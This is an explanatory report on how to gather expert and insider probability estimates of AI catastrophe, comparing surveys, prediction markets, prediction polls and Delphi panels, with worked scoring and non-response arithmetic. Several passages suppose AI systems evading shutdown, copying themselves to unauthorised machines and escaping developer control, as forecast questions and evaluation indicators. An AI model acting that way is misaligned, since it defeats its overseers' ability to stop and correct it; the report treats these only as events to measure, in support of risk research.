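# Surveys, prediction markets or Delphi panels: choosing how to gather expert and insider judgments of AI risk

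## What the methods are and what they must achieve

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting people's judgments, usually as probabilities. Engineers and governments use it when there are too few past events on record to calculate a risk. Advanced AI is an extreme case because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so estimates of its risk have to rely on the judgment of experts and insiders. Experts are people with recognised knowledge of AI or of a field in which AI could do harm. Insiders are current and recent employees and contractors of AI companies who know things the public does not. The main methods for collecting their judgments are surveys, prediction polls, prediction markets and Delphi panels.

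In September 2026, public estimates of AI risk differed widely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), agreed and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had put a related question to a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic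 Risk Forecasts* (2026).

These figures describe different events. Hubinger's is the death of every human within ten years. The panel's is a catastrophe before 2050, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. This difference makes the disagreement wider, because any extinction before 2036 would also count as a catastrophe before 2050. Someone who gives extinction more than 10% must therefore give the panel's event more than 10% too, which is over five times the panel's median.

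The gap alone does not show who is right, because the people and the ways of asking also differ. Hubinger works inside one company and volunteered a number in public, in reply to a colleague's resignation. The panellists answered a question with set wording, one among many, and the institute took the median, so a large minority could have answered above 10%. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement about the speed of AI progress. When the institute told panellists to assume rapid progress up to 2030, their median for 2050 rose to 5%.

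Other public estimates from the same months are even harder to compare, because nobody defined a common event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites the same 25% as a chance of human extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two numbers in one lecture in November 2026. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his figure for a takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reported "maybe 20 percent", his figure for AI disrupting normal life within a year through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Both reports are fair, but a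 reader who compared only the percentages would think Christiano had given two answers to one question.

Many who spoke gave no number. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, backed Coxon without one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote of not knowing "what my probabilities are on literal extinction". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that, among outside researchers, Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, while Gary Marcus knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Hubinger's figure is therefore evidence of Hubinger's own view, but little evidence of the distribution of opinion among AI company staff, which an elicitation method would try to measure.

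### The four methods

One example question will serve for all four methods: will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2030? The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a version with a 2050 deadline, and the median expert answered 62%. With the earlier deadline, someone can settle the question as yes or no within a few years, using criteria fixed in advance, a step forecasters call resolution.

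A survey asks people questions once or at intervals and doesn't reward them for being right. A researcher might email a question to 2,000 people who have published machine-learning papers, receive 300 replies and report the median. This is cheap and works even for questions that will never resolve. But the 300 may hold different views from the 1,700 who didn't reply (non-response bias), and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Nolan recounts that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the probability of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but at 10% when asked about loss of control over AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way that outcome could happen, so it should have received the lower probability.

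In a prediction poll, people state a probability, can change it as news arrives, and receive a score once the question resolves. A participant might enter 15% in January 2027 and raise it to 30% after a cyberattack shuts down a hospital network. A common design averages the score over every day the question stays open, so an accurate forecast made early improves the score more than one made in the last week. The organiser builds up a record for each person, so aggregation (combining many answers into one) can give more weight to those who have done well. People with a record of accuracy in earlier scored tournaments are called superforecasters.

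A prediction market rewards accuracy with money instead of a score. Participants trade a contract that pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 15 cents, observers read the price as a 15% probability. A trader who believes the true chance is 25% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes it is 5% sells, which pushes the price down. Traders don't have to explain their views. A trader's influence on the price depends on how much money they are willing to stake, which may not reflect how much they know.

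A Delphi panel answers anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds each member sees the group's answers and reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on running such panels with language models, credits the basic design to Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 work. On the sample question, first-round answers might range from 5% to 70%. The written reasons might show that some panellists counted a crash of a self-driving bus as an AI-driven event and others did not. Once the organisers clear that up, the second round shows how much of the spread came from real disagreement.

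Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study of this kind in late 2025 with 272 experts, three rounds and 24 types of AI risk. They say they chose the method partly to remove such misunderstandings and partly to weaken conformity and deference to status. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These estimates are much higher than the 2% above, but "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the estimates are means, which a few high answers can pull upwards. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

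### How a score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the same term for the "no" side, which doubles every score and changes no ranking.)

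Suppose a forecaster privately believes the sample question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, and wonders whether to say 50% in order to sound the alarm. By the forecaster's own lights, the two answers have these expected scores:

- saying 20%: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16
- saying 50%: 0.2 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

A forecaster earns the best expected score by answering honestly, whatever they believe. If q is their private belief and p is the probability they report, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper.

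Quadratic scoring only weakly discourages people from misreporting small probabilities. Someone who believes 2% but says 5% expects to score only 0.03², or 0.0009 of a point, worse than by answering honestly. A person who cares about the policy debate might well accept that loss to influence it.

### What a good method must achieve

**Accuracy** is how closely the answers match what later happens. The Brier score measures it directly on resolved questions. Accuracy includes calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events a forecaster puts at 10% should occur. For unresolved questions, the only evidence is indirect, mainly how the same people did on shorter-term, more ordinary questions. How well that skill carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe is unknown.

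**Resistance to manipulation** is how hard it is for someone with a stake in the result to move it. Anthropic had such a stake in September 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics suspected AI companies of hyping their products to raise valuations and to invite regulation that would favour incumbents. Coxon described the opposite distortion, with executives and senior researchers sounding sensible to the press and voicing fear in private. A method has to cope with both. Surveys have no penalty for lying. A liar loses points in a prediction poll and money in a market, though a rich manipulator may be able to afford the loss. In a Delphi panel, the liar has to give a reason, which the other panellists can read.

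**Participation** is whether enough of the right people answer and keep answering. A market needs traders on both sides of a question, and a Delphi panel needs the same people to come back for every round. There is some evidence that insiders will respond to requests for their views. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving a series of probabilities.

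**Confidentiality** means that a person can answer without an employer, the other participants or the public connecting the answer to them. A stricter version also hides that the person took part. Saeri and colleagues met the looser standard. They collected ratings anonymously and published them only in aggregate, but many of the panellists are named among the paper's authors. That suits an academic but would not suit an employee whose company forbids outside comment. Speaking out can also be expensive. According to The Next Web, Coxon left two months before a grant of Anthropic equity would have vested.

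The criteria conflict with each other. Confidentiality and resistance to manipulation conflict most, because an organiser who knows nothing about the respondents cannot tell forty insiders from one person answering forty times.

### Why AI danger is hard for every method

The worst events have no precedent. In nuclear power, engineers can list the ways a plant fails; the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a severe accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this approach fits general-purpose AI poorly, because nobody can list its failures in advance. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, goes further, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, so an "alignment science lead"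 has no special authority to put a number on the risk. Gold's premise is correct, and it counts against the panel's 2% as much as against Hubinger's 10%. It is a weaker argument for giving up numbers altogether. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano writing in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI. That phrase rests on a guess just as uncertain, and readers cannot compare it with anyone else's.

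Scoring rules also do little to distinguish between forecasters when events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% probability, another gives it 2%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, both excellent. The first gave "no" a 90% probability and the second gave it 98%, so the outcome shifts the odds in favour of the second by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take roughly 35 independent questions of this kind, all resolving "no", and nobody has that many about AI catastrophes.

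Forecasts with distant deadlines also take a long time to score. A forecast for 2050 won't be scored for 24 years, and a trader's stake stays locked up for as long. Forecasts of extinction could be scored only if it didn't happen, in which case the person who said 0% would do best. A contract that pays out only when everyone is dead is worth nothing to its holder, so its price should be near zero whatever traders believe. Opinions also change much faster than these deadlines arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that between two large surveys a year apart, researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They also list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

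Few people are qualified to judge AI risk, and most of them know only part of the problem. Estimating the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, takes knowledge of both AI models and virology, which one person rarely has. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. Recruiting more people of the same kind makes the average more stable but doesn't correct the blind spots they share. Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small field, where a job title, an employer and a year of joining may together describe only three or four people.

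Confidentiality agreements cover some of the most useful evidence. Insiders see models before the public does, so Axios thought it reckless to ignore their warnings, even though it called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies are best placed to measure this, and outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs. A panel of only outsiders may therefore reason well and still lack the most important fact. Insiders can give a probability that takes that fact into account, but their confidentiality agreements usually stop them from explaining how they reached that probability.

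## Writing questions that experts can answer and events can settle

Insiders can report facts as well as estimate probabilities. Someone on a company's staff knows whether its newest model has already tried to get round a shutdown order, but people can only estimate the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. An organiser who wants both answers has to ask for them separately, because no method handles every kind of judgment well.

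| Kind of judgment | Example | Which methods can work |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term event, which resolves within about two years | A government blocks the release of an AI model by the end of 2028 | All four. Scores and payouts arrive soon enough to matter to the people answering. |
| Distant event, which resolves decades from now or never | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Surveys and Delphi panels. A prediction poll or market has no outcome to reward, unless the organiser settles it by other respondents' answers. |
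| Conditional judgment | If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, a catastrophe follows by 2050 | Surveys and Delphi panels. Polls and markets also work if the condition and the event both resolve soon; if the condition fails, the organiser cancels the question. |
| Insider fact | A developer has recorded an incident that it has not made public | Confidential surveys of insiders. A market cannot pay out until the fact becomes public, and a Delphi panellist who gives reasons may disclose the secret. |

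Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with horizons of up to two years, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on them. The superforecasters had given AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the AI experts had given it 3%. Near-term questions can be scored, but in this case the scores gave no reason to prefer either long-term estimate.

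### Threshold, horizon, source of truth and scale

Many harm questions set a threshold in deaths or dollars, whichever comes first, and the two halves are often badly mismatched. The institute's expert panel, LEAP, forecast an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2 billion. Fifty deaths is so much easier to reach than $100 billion in damage that most respondents are in effect forecasting the deaths alone. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues set its threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question from the play-money market Manifold, avoids the mismatch by counting each death as $10 million of damage.

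The threshold also has to define "caused by AI". The same Manifold question requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI. Another, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires the AI to be the primary cause, judged by who is legally or morally at fault. A third, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause…*, excludes deaths that follow from human decisions in which AI was only a tool. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware that the gang could not have written itself, and patients die when hospitals lose their records. This incident would plausibly count under the first question but not under the other two.

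A calendar date is a better deadline than "within three years", which ends later for someone who answers in June than for someone who answers in March. The question should also state whether the harm itself must occur before the deadline or only the event that leads to it, and how long after the deadline new evidence will still count.

The source of truth is the document or body that decides the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute used losses reported to the FBI for cybercrime and an Economist Intelligence Unit index for democratic decline. Both sources will probably still exist in 2031. Even so, unforeseen outcomes occur. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. The institute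 ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released, though a reader who saw only the headline would probably have said it did.

Precise criteria can also leave out some of what people fear. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to include permanent dystopia in its definition of existential catastrophe but could not find satisfying criteria for it, so it kept only extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. One reader replied that this covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from an AI takeover, since AI systems could seize power while the economy grew and most people lived. The institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but that wording included a future in which people gladly defer to AI advisers. Asking respondents how much of their worry falls outside the definition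 would at least show how large the omission is.

### Percentages or odds

The response scale can change people's answers more than any argument does. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the best-known demonstration in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute recruited several hundred members of the public online through Prolific and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

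The institute then gave the same people a list of rare events and their true probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them again, this time to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The design changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which change caused the difference. A follow-up suggests it was the examples. When the institute removed the lowest one, several respondents picked the new lowest number. Karger thought these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might have used the lowest number just to mean "very unlikely."

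As of that September 2024 interview, the institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Experts with settled views may well move less than the public, but a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would still turn 3% into roughly 1 in 25,000. Experts' answers already vary widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

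The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such numbers carry no authority by themselves. This experiment makes that hard to dispute for a single estimate of extinction risk. Comparisons between answers on the same scale are more defensible, although a ratio found when people answer in percentages might not hold when they answer in odds.

Organisers can choose a scale by asking about rare events with known frequencies and seeing which format brings people closest to the truth. In the interview, Rodriguez put the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After Karger mentioned the lightning figure, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. Karger's team was running a larger test, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more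 accurate answers. Until there is a settled result, it is prudent to give random halves of the sample different formats and publish both medians.

### Two results from 2026

LEAP's panelists answer the institute's questions in waves. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median superforecaster gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the general public. Experts also gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035, if it happened at all. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives a chance of about 15.5% by 2031, but this is a rough estimate because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.

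The highest-rated risk in the Delphi study was AI that gains dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The panel gave it a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030. The Delphi experts therefore seem to have considered a catastrophe from one source more likely than the LEAP experts considered a much smaller harm from any source, over slightly less time. But the questions differ in several ways, so this may not mean that one of the panels is badly wrong.

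- The harm. A million deaths would satisfy both definitions. The Delphi rubric also counts intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy, which need not kill anybody. It also covers harm that builds up over five years, while LEAP's question requires an event.
- The scenario. The Delphi experts assumed that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards. LEAP's 62% carries no such assumption.
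- The summary. The 21.5% is a mean and the 62% a median. If nine experts say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.01% and the mean about 1%.
- The scale. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea, who spread the points evenly, would give catastrophe 20%. The panel did not simply do that, since its mean severity for this risk was 3.49 out of 5 and an even spread gives 3, but the layout may still have pulled small probabilities up.
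- The panel. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers: in an earlier wave, LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025) counted 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff among 277 experts. The Delphi study chose its own experts, who answered about half a year earlier.

The study's 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only how precisely the study measured this panel's mean. A different rubric could shift the mean by more than that.

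Saeri and colleagues published their data, so anyone can compute the medians and remove one of the differences between the studies. The differences in rubric and scenario can't be removed afterwards, and the only remedy is to ask one panel the other's question. Comparisons within each study are safer. The Delphi experts judged dangerous capabilities more likely to end in catastrophe than a race between AI developers (16.6%), using the same rubric and scale for both. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered identically worded questions, and their answers differed by eight points, which is small compared with their gap from the public.

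### Conditional questions

Wave 9 also asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, with more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
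|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Conditional questions split a disagreement into parts. Two people who differ about 2050 may agree on how dangerous rapid progress would be and differ only on whether it is coming. They also allow a check on consistency, because the overall chance must equal the average of the conditional chances, weighted by how likely each scenario is. In 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. With the panel's overall 2% for 2050, the chance m under moderate progress has to satisfy

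0.28 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% + 0.49 × m = 2%

which gives m ≈ 1.2%. That is a possible answer, though a surprising one, since it puts moderate progress almost level with slow. On these figures the rapid scenario, with under a quarter of the probability, accounts for more than half of the total risk. The check mixes means with medians and 2025 with 2026. The weights are not quite probabilities either, because panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030.

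The fivefold ratio also reflects more than speed. Panellists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but a world with rapid progress may also have weak regulation or an arms race, and the conditional answers include whatever else respondents imagine coming with it. To find out what slowing AI down would achieve, the organiser has to ask about a particular measure and tell respondents what to hold fixed.

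### Cruxes

A crux is a near-term question whose answer would most change someone's belief about a long-term one. In April and May 2023, the institute looked for cruxes with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, started with a median estimate of a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median for the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, was 0.10%. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The medians ended at 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why the estimates barely moved.

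To measure a crux, an organiser collects three numbers: the chance c that the near-term event happens, the long-term probability if it does (P₁), and the long-term probability if it does not (P₀). A consistent person's present belief is

P = c × P₁ + (1 − c) × P₀

The institute illustrates this with a concerned participant whose belief is at 25% and who gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their belief falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, but the belief moves by about 7.5 points on average, which makes the crux a strong one. The formula also implies that people can't expect a big shift from a question whose answer they are almost sure of.

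One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the long-term risk from 0.1% to 1%. Concerned participants would be somewhat less worried if years passed without one. The institute still expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Near-term economic effects, though often debated in public, were weak cruxes.

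This result will disappoint anyone who hoped a few years of evidence would settle the argument. Part of the reason is that the groups disagree mostly about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of severe outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. No question that resolves by 2030 can reveal much about when in that period such outcomes would occur. The exercise is still useful because it lets an organiser choose indicators by how much they would change people's views.

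### The running example

LEAP's question with 50 deaths counts accidents, cyberattacks and military systems, so its 62% reveals little about the danger that Coxon and Christiano described, in which AI slips out of human control. A narrower question will serve for the chapters that follow:

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an AI system escape its developer's control and cause serious harm?*

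- Escape. Against its developer's instructions, the system copies itself to computers that nobody has authorised it to use, or keeps acting for 24 hours after the developer first tries to stop it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to run, whoever runs it takes the developer's place.
- Exclusions. It does not count if people steal a model, or if they direct it to do the harm.
- Serious harm. The escaped system causes at least $1 billion in damage by the deadline, counting each death as $10 million. The harm would not have happened without the escape.
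- Source of truth. A government agency, a court or the developer publishes a report of the event by 30 June 2030. Three judges, whom the organiser names before anyone answers, settle disputes by majority vote. Without a published report, the question resolves no.
- Scale. Respondents type a percentage with as many decimals as they like, and the form shows the same number as "1 in X" before they confirm it.

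The organiser should test the wording on invented cases before sending it out. A ransomware gang's attack resolves no, because people directed the harm. A trading program that loses $2 billion in ten minutes but then obeys the off switch also resolves no. Suppose instead that an agent copies itself to rented servers and attacks a payment network, causing $600 million in losses and 45 deaths in hospitals that lose their systems. Counting each death as $10 million, the total is $1.05 billion and the question resolves yes. With 35 deaths, the total would be $950 million and the question would resolve no. Some people will object to that result, as they would with any threshold.

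Because only published reports count, the question resolves no if a company hides an escape. An insider who expects concealment should therefore answer with a lower probability than they assign to the escape itself. A companion question can ask for the probability that an escape happens and stays secret.

Three nearer indicators go with the question:

1. By 31 December 2027, METR or another evaluator independent of the developer reports that a model, in at least half its attempts, copied itself to a new machine, obtained the resources to keep running and evaded a shutdown.
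2. By 31 December 2027, a developer or government agency reports an escape as defined above, with any amount of harm or none.
3. In the six months before answering, the respondent's employer recorded an incident in which staff needed more than an hour to stop a model that was acting against instructions. The options are yes, no and don't know.

Before using the first two, the organiser has to check that no published report would already resolve them. Respondents then give the main probability as things stand, if the indicator happens, and if it does not. Suppose someone says 4% overall, gives the evaluator's finding a 30% chance, and would go to 9% if it came. Their probability if it does not come must then be (4 − 0.3 × 9) / 0.7, or about 1.9%. If they leave that answer at 4%, the form can point out the mistake while they can still correct it.

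The third indicator is an insider fact that may never be settled in public. The organiser can still compare answers from people at the same company, since they are describing the same incidents. If half say yes and half say no, the question is loosely worded, some staff are guessing, or someone is lying.

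## Surveying researchers and correcting for those who do not reply

A well-worded question still has to reach the right people, and most of them will not answer it. In two of the largest surveys of AI researchers, 85% and 96% of the people invited are missing from the results. Careful recruiting can reduce that share, but the organiser still has to estimate how much the missing answers could change the result.

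The best-documented attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they had still not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by mid-April 2026. The latest available figures therefore come from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

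### Running the survey

The organiser first decides whose opinions to measure, using a rule that someone else could apply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defined its population as everyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, used a wider rule for its mid-2024 survey. It included anyone who had posted a paper to the AI sections of a large preprint archive since 2020, which brought in scientists who only use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Either rule is defensible, but "AI researchers" in a headline could mean either group. Both rules miss company staff who don't publish, so reaching them takes other methods.

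The next step is to build a contact list. AI Impacts wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. The London team collected 165,226 names and emailed a random sample of 99,516. Writing to named individuals stops a survey from spreading among friends who already agree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only partly followed this approach. Most of the 1,090 people on Field's list were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge.

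Survey results can be very misleading when respondents choose themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience of an event at Harvard answered a slightly adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, while the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed was 5%. The wording, answer format and date also differed, but who chose to attend probably explains much of the gap.

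The invitation should reveal as little about the survey's topic as it can while still being true. AI Impacts described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This wording avoids attracting people who fear extinction or putting off people who find the subject silly. People must be free to leave once they see the questions.

AI Impacts sent an advance notice and many reminders, and paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes. It received 2,778 replies, which it counts as 15% of those it contacted. The London team sent two reminders and paid nothing. Of those it invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. AI Impacts' response rate was about two to three times the London team's, depending on whether one counts those who started or those who finished. The two surveys also covered different populations, so payment may not explain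 the whole difference.

Before launch, AI Impacts asked test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud how they understood each question. It then gave different versions of the same question to random groups, which measures how much the wording matters. One group gave the year by which they thought machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other group gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Changing "every task" to "all occupations" moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

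The extinction question came in four versions, three with a median answer of 5% and one with 10%. So many people answer in round numbers that the median can stay the same even when opinion shifts. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction is more revealing, and it ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. An organiser should publish the whole range. For this report's running question about an AI system that escapes control, the organiser could ask a random half of respondents for the probability of an escape by the end of 2029, and the other half for the year by which they think that probability reaches 5%.

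Last, the organiser compares those who replied with those who did not. AI Impacts looked up public details of many non-respondents and found that women replied at about 66% of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. The standard correction divides each answer's weight by the group's relative response rate, so each woman's answer gets a weight of about 1.5.

This weighting usually changes little. Suppose women are 10% of the population and 6.6% of respondents, and that 30% of women and 41% of men put the risk at 10% or more. The share giving that answer is 40.3% before weighting and 39.9% after. Weighting can correct only for traits that the organiser can look up for everyone, such as gender or country, and not directly for what non-respondents believe.

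### How much the missing answers could matter

The most common suspicion about AI Impacts is that researchers worried about AI risk recognise its name and reply to its surveys more often. Simple arithmetic shows how much this would affect the results.

Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is within the range AI Impacts found. With a 15% response rate and no further assumptions, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 6%, if no non-respondent would have answered that way, or as high as 91%, if all of them would have. To narrow this down, the organiser has to assume something about who replies. If s is the share among respondents, and such people are k times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share t is

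t = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 40% of replies come from worried researchers, and they are three times as likely to reply as others, the share of invited researchers who are worried, t, is 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. If 20,000 researchers were invited and 3,000 replied, 1,200 of the replies would be from worried researchers. About 3,640 of those invited would be worried, and a third of them would have replied, compared with one in nine of the rest.

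| How much likelier worried people are to reply | True share who put the risk at 10% or more | Worried people who replied | Others who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% | 11% | 21% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 times | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 times | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 12% | 51% | 10% |

Sampling error is small in comparison, at about two percentage points either way for 2,778 replies, so a larger survey with the same response rate would hardly help.

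AI Impacts has several pieces of evidence that a ratio of three is too high. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk below 10%, the share of people putting it at 10% or more would fall only from 40% to 34%. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that the figure is so high. If all of those were unworried and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share would be about 37%. People with first degrees in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risk estimates, which biases the share downward.

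The most telling check compares respondents who had thought little about the subject with everyone else. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who chose "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of extinction or similar of 5%, the same as for all respondents, so worried people who sought out the survey can't be the reason for the 5%. Overall, the evidence fits a ratio of up to about 1.5, which would put the true share between 30% and 40%, better than it fits a ratio of three.

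This check also weakens the survey, because the 5% reflects little expertise if people who cannot remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else. Members of the public also answered 5% when asked about extinction from any cause, but changed their answers after seeing a list of rare events. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough, and makes the more modest claim that they disprove the idea that nobody in AI is worried. The survey supports this claim. Even at a ratio of five, 12% of the 20,000 people invited, or over 2,000 researchers, would put the risk at 10% or more.

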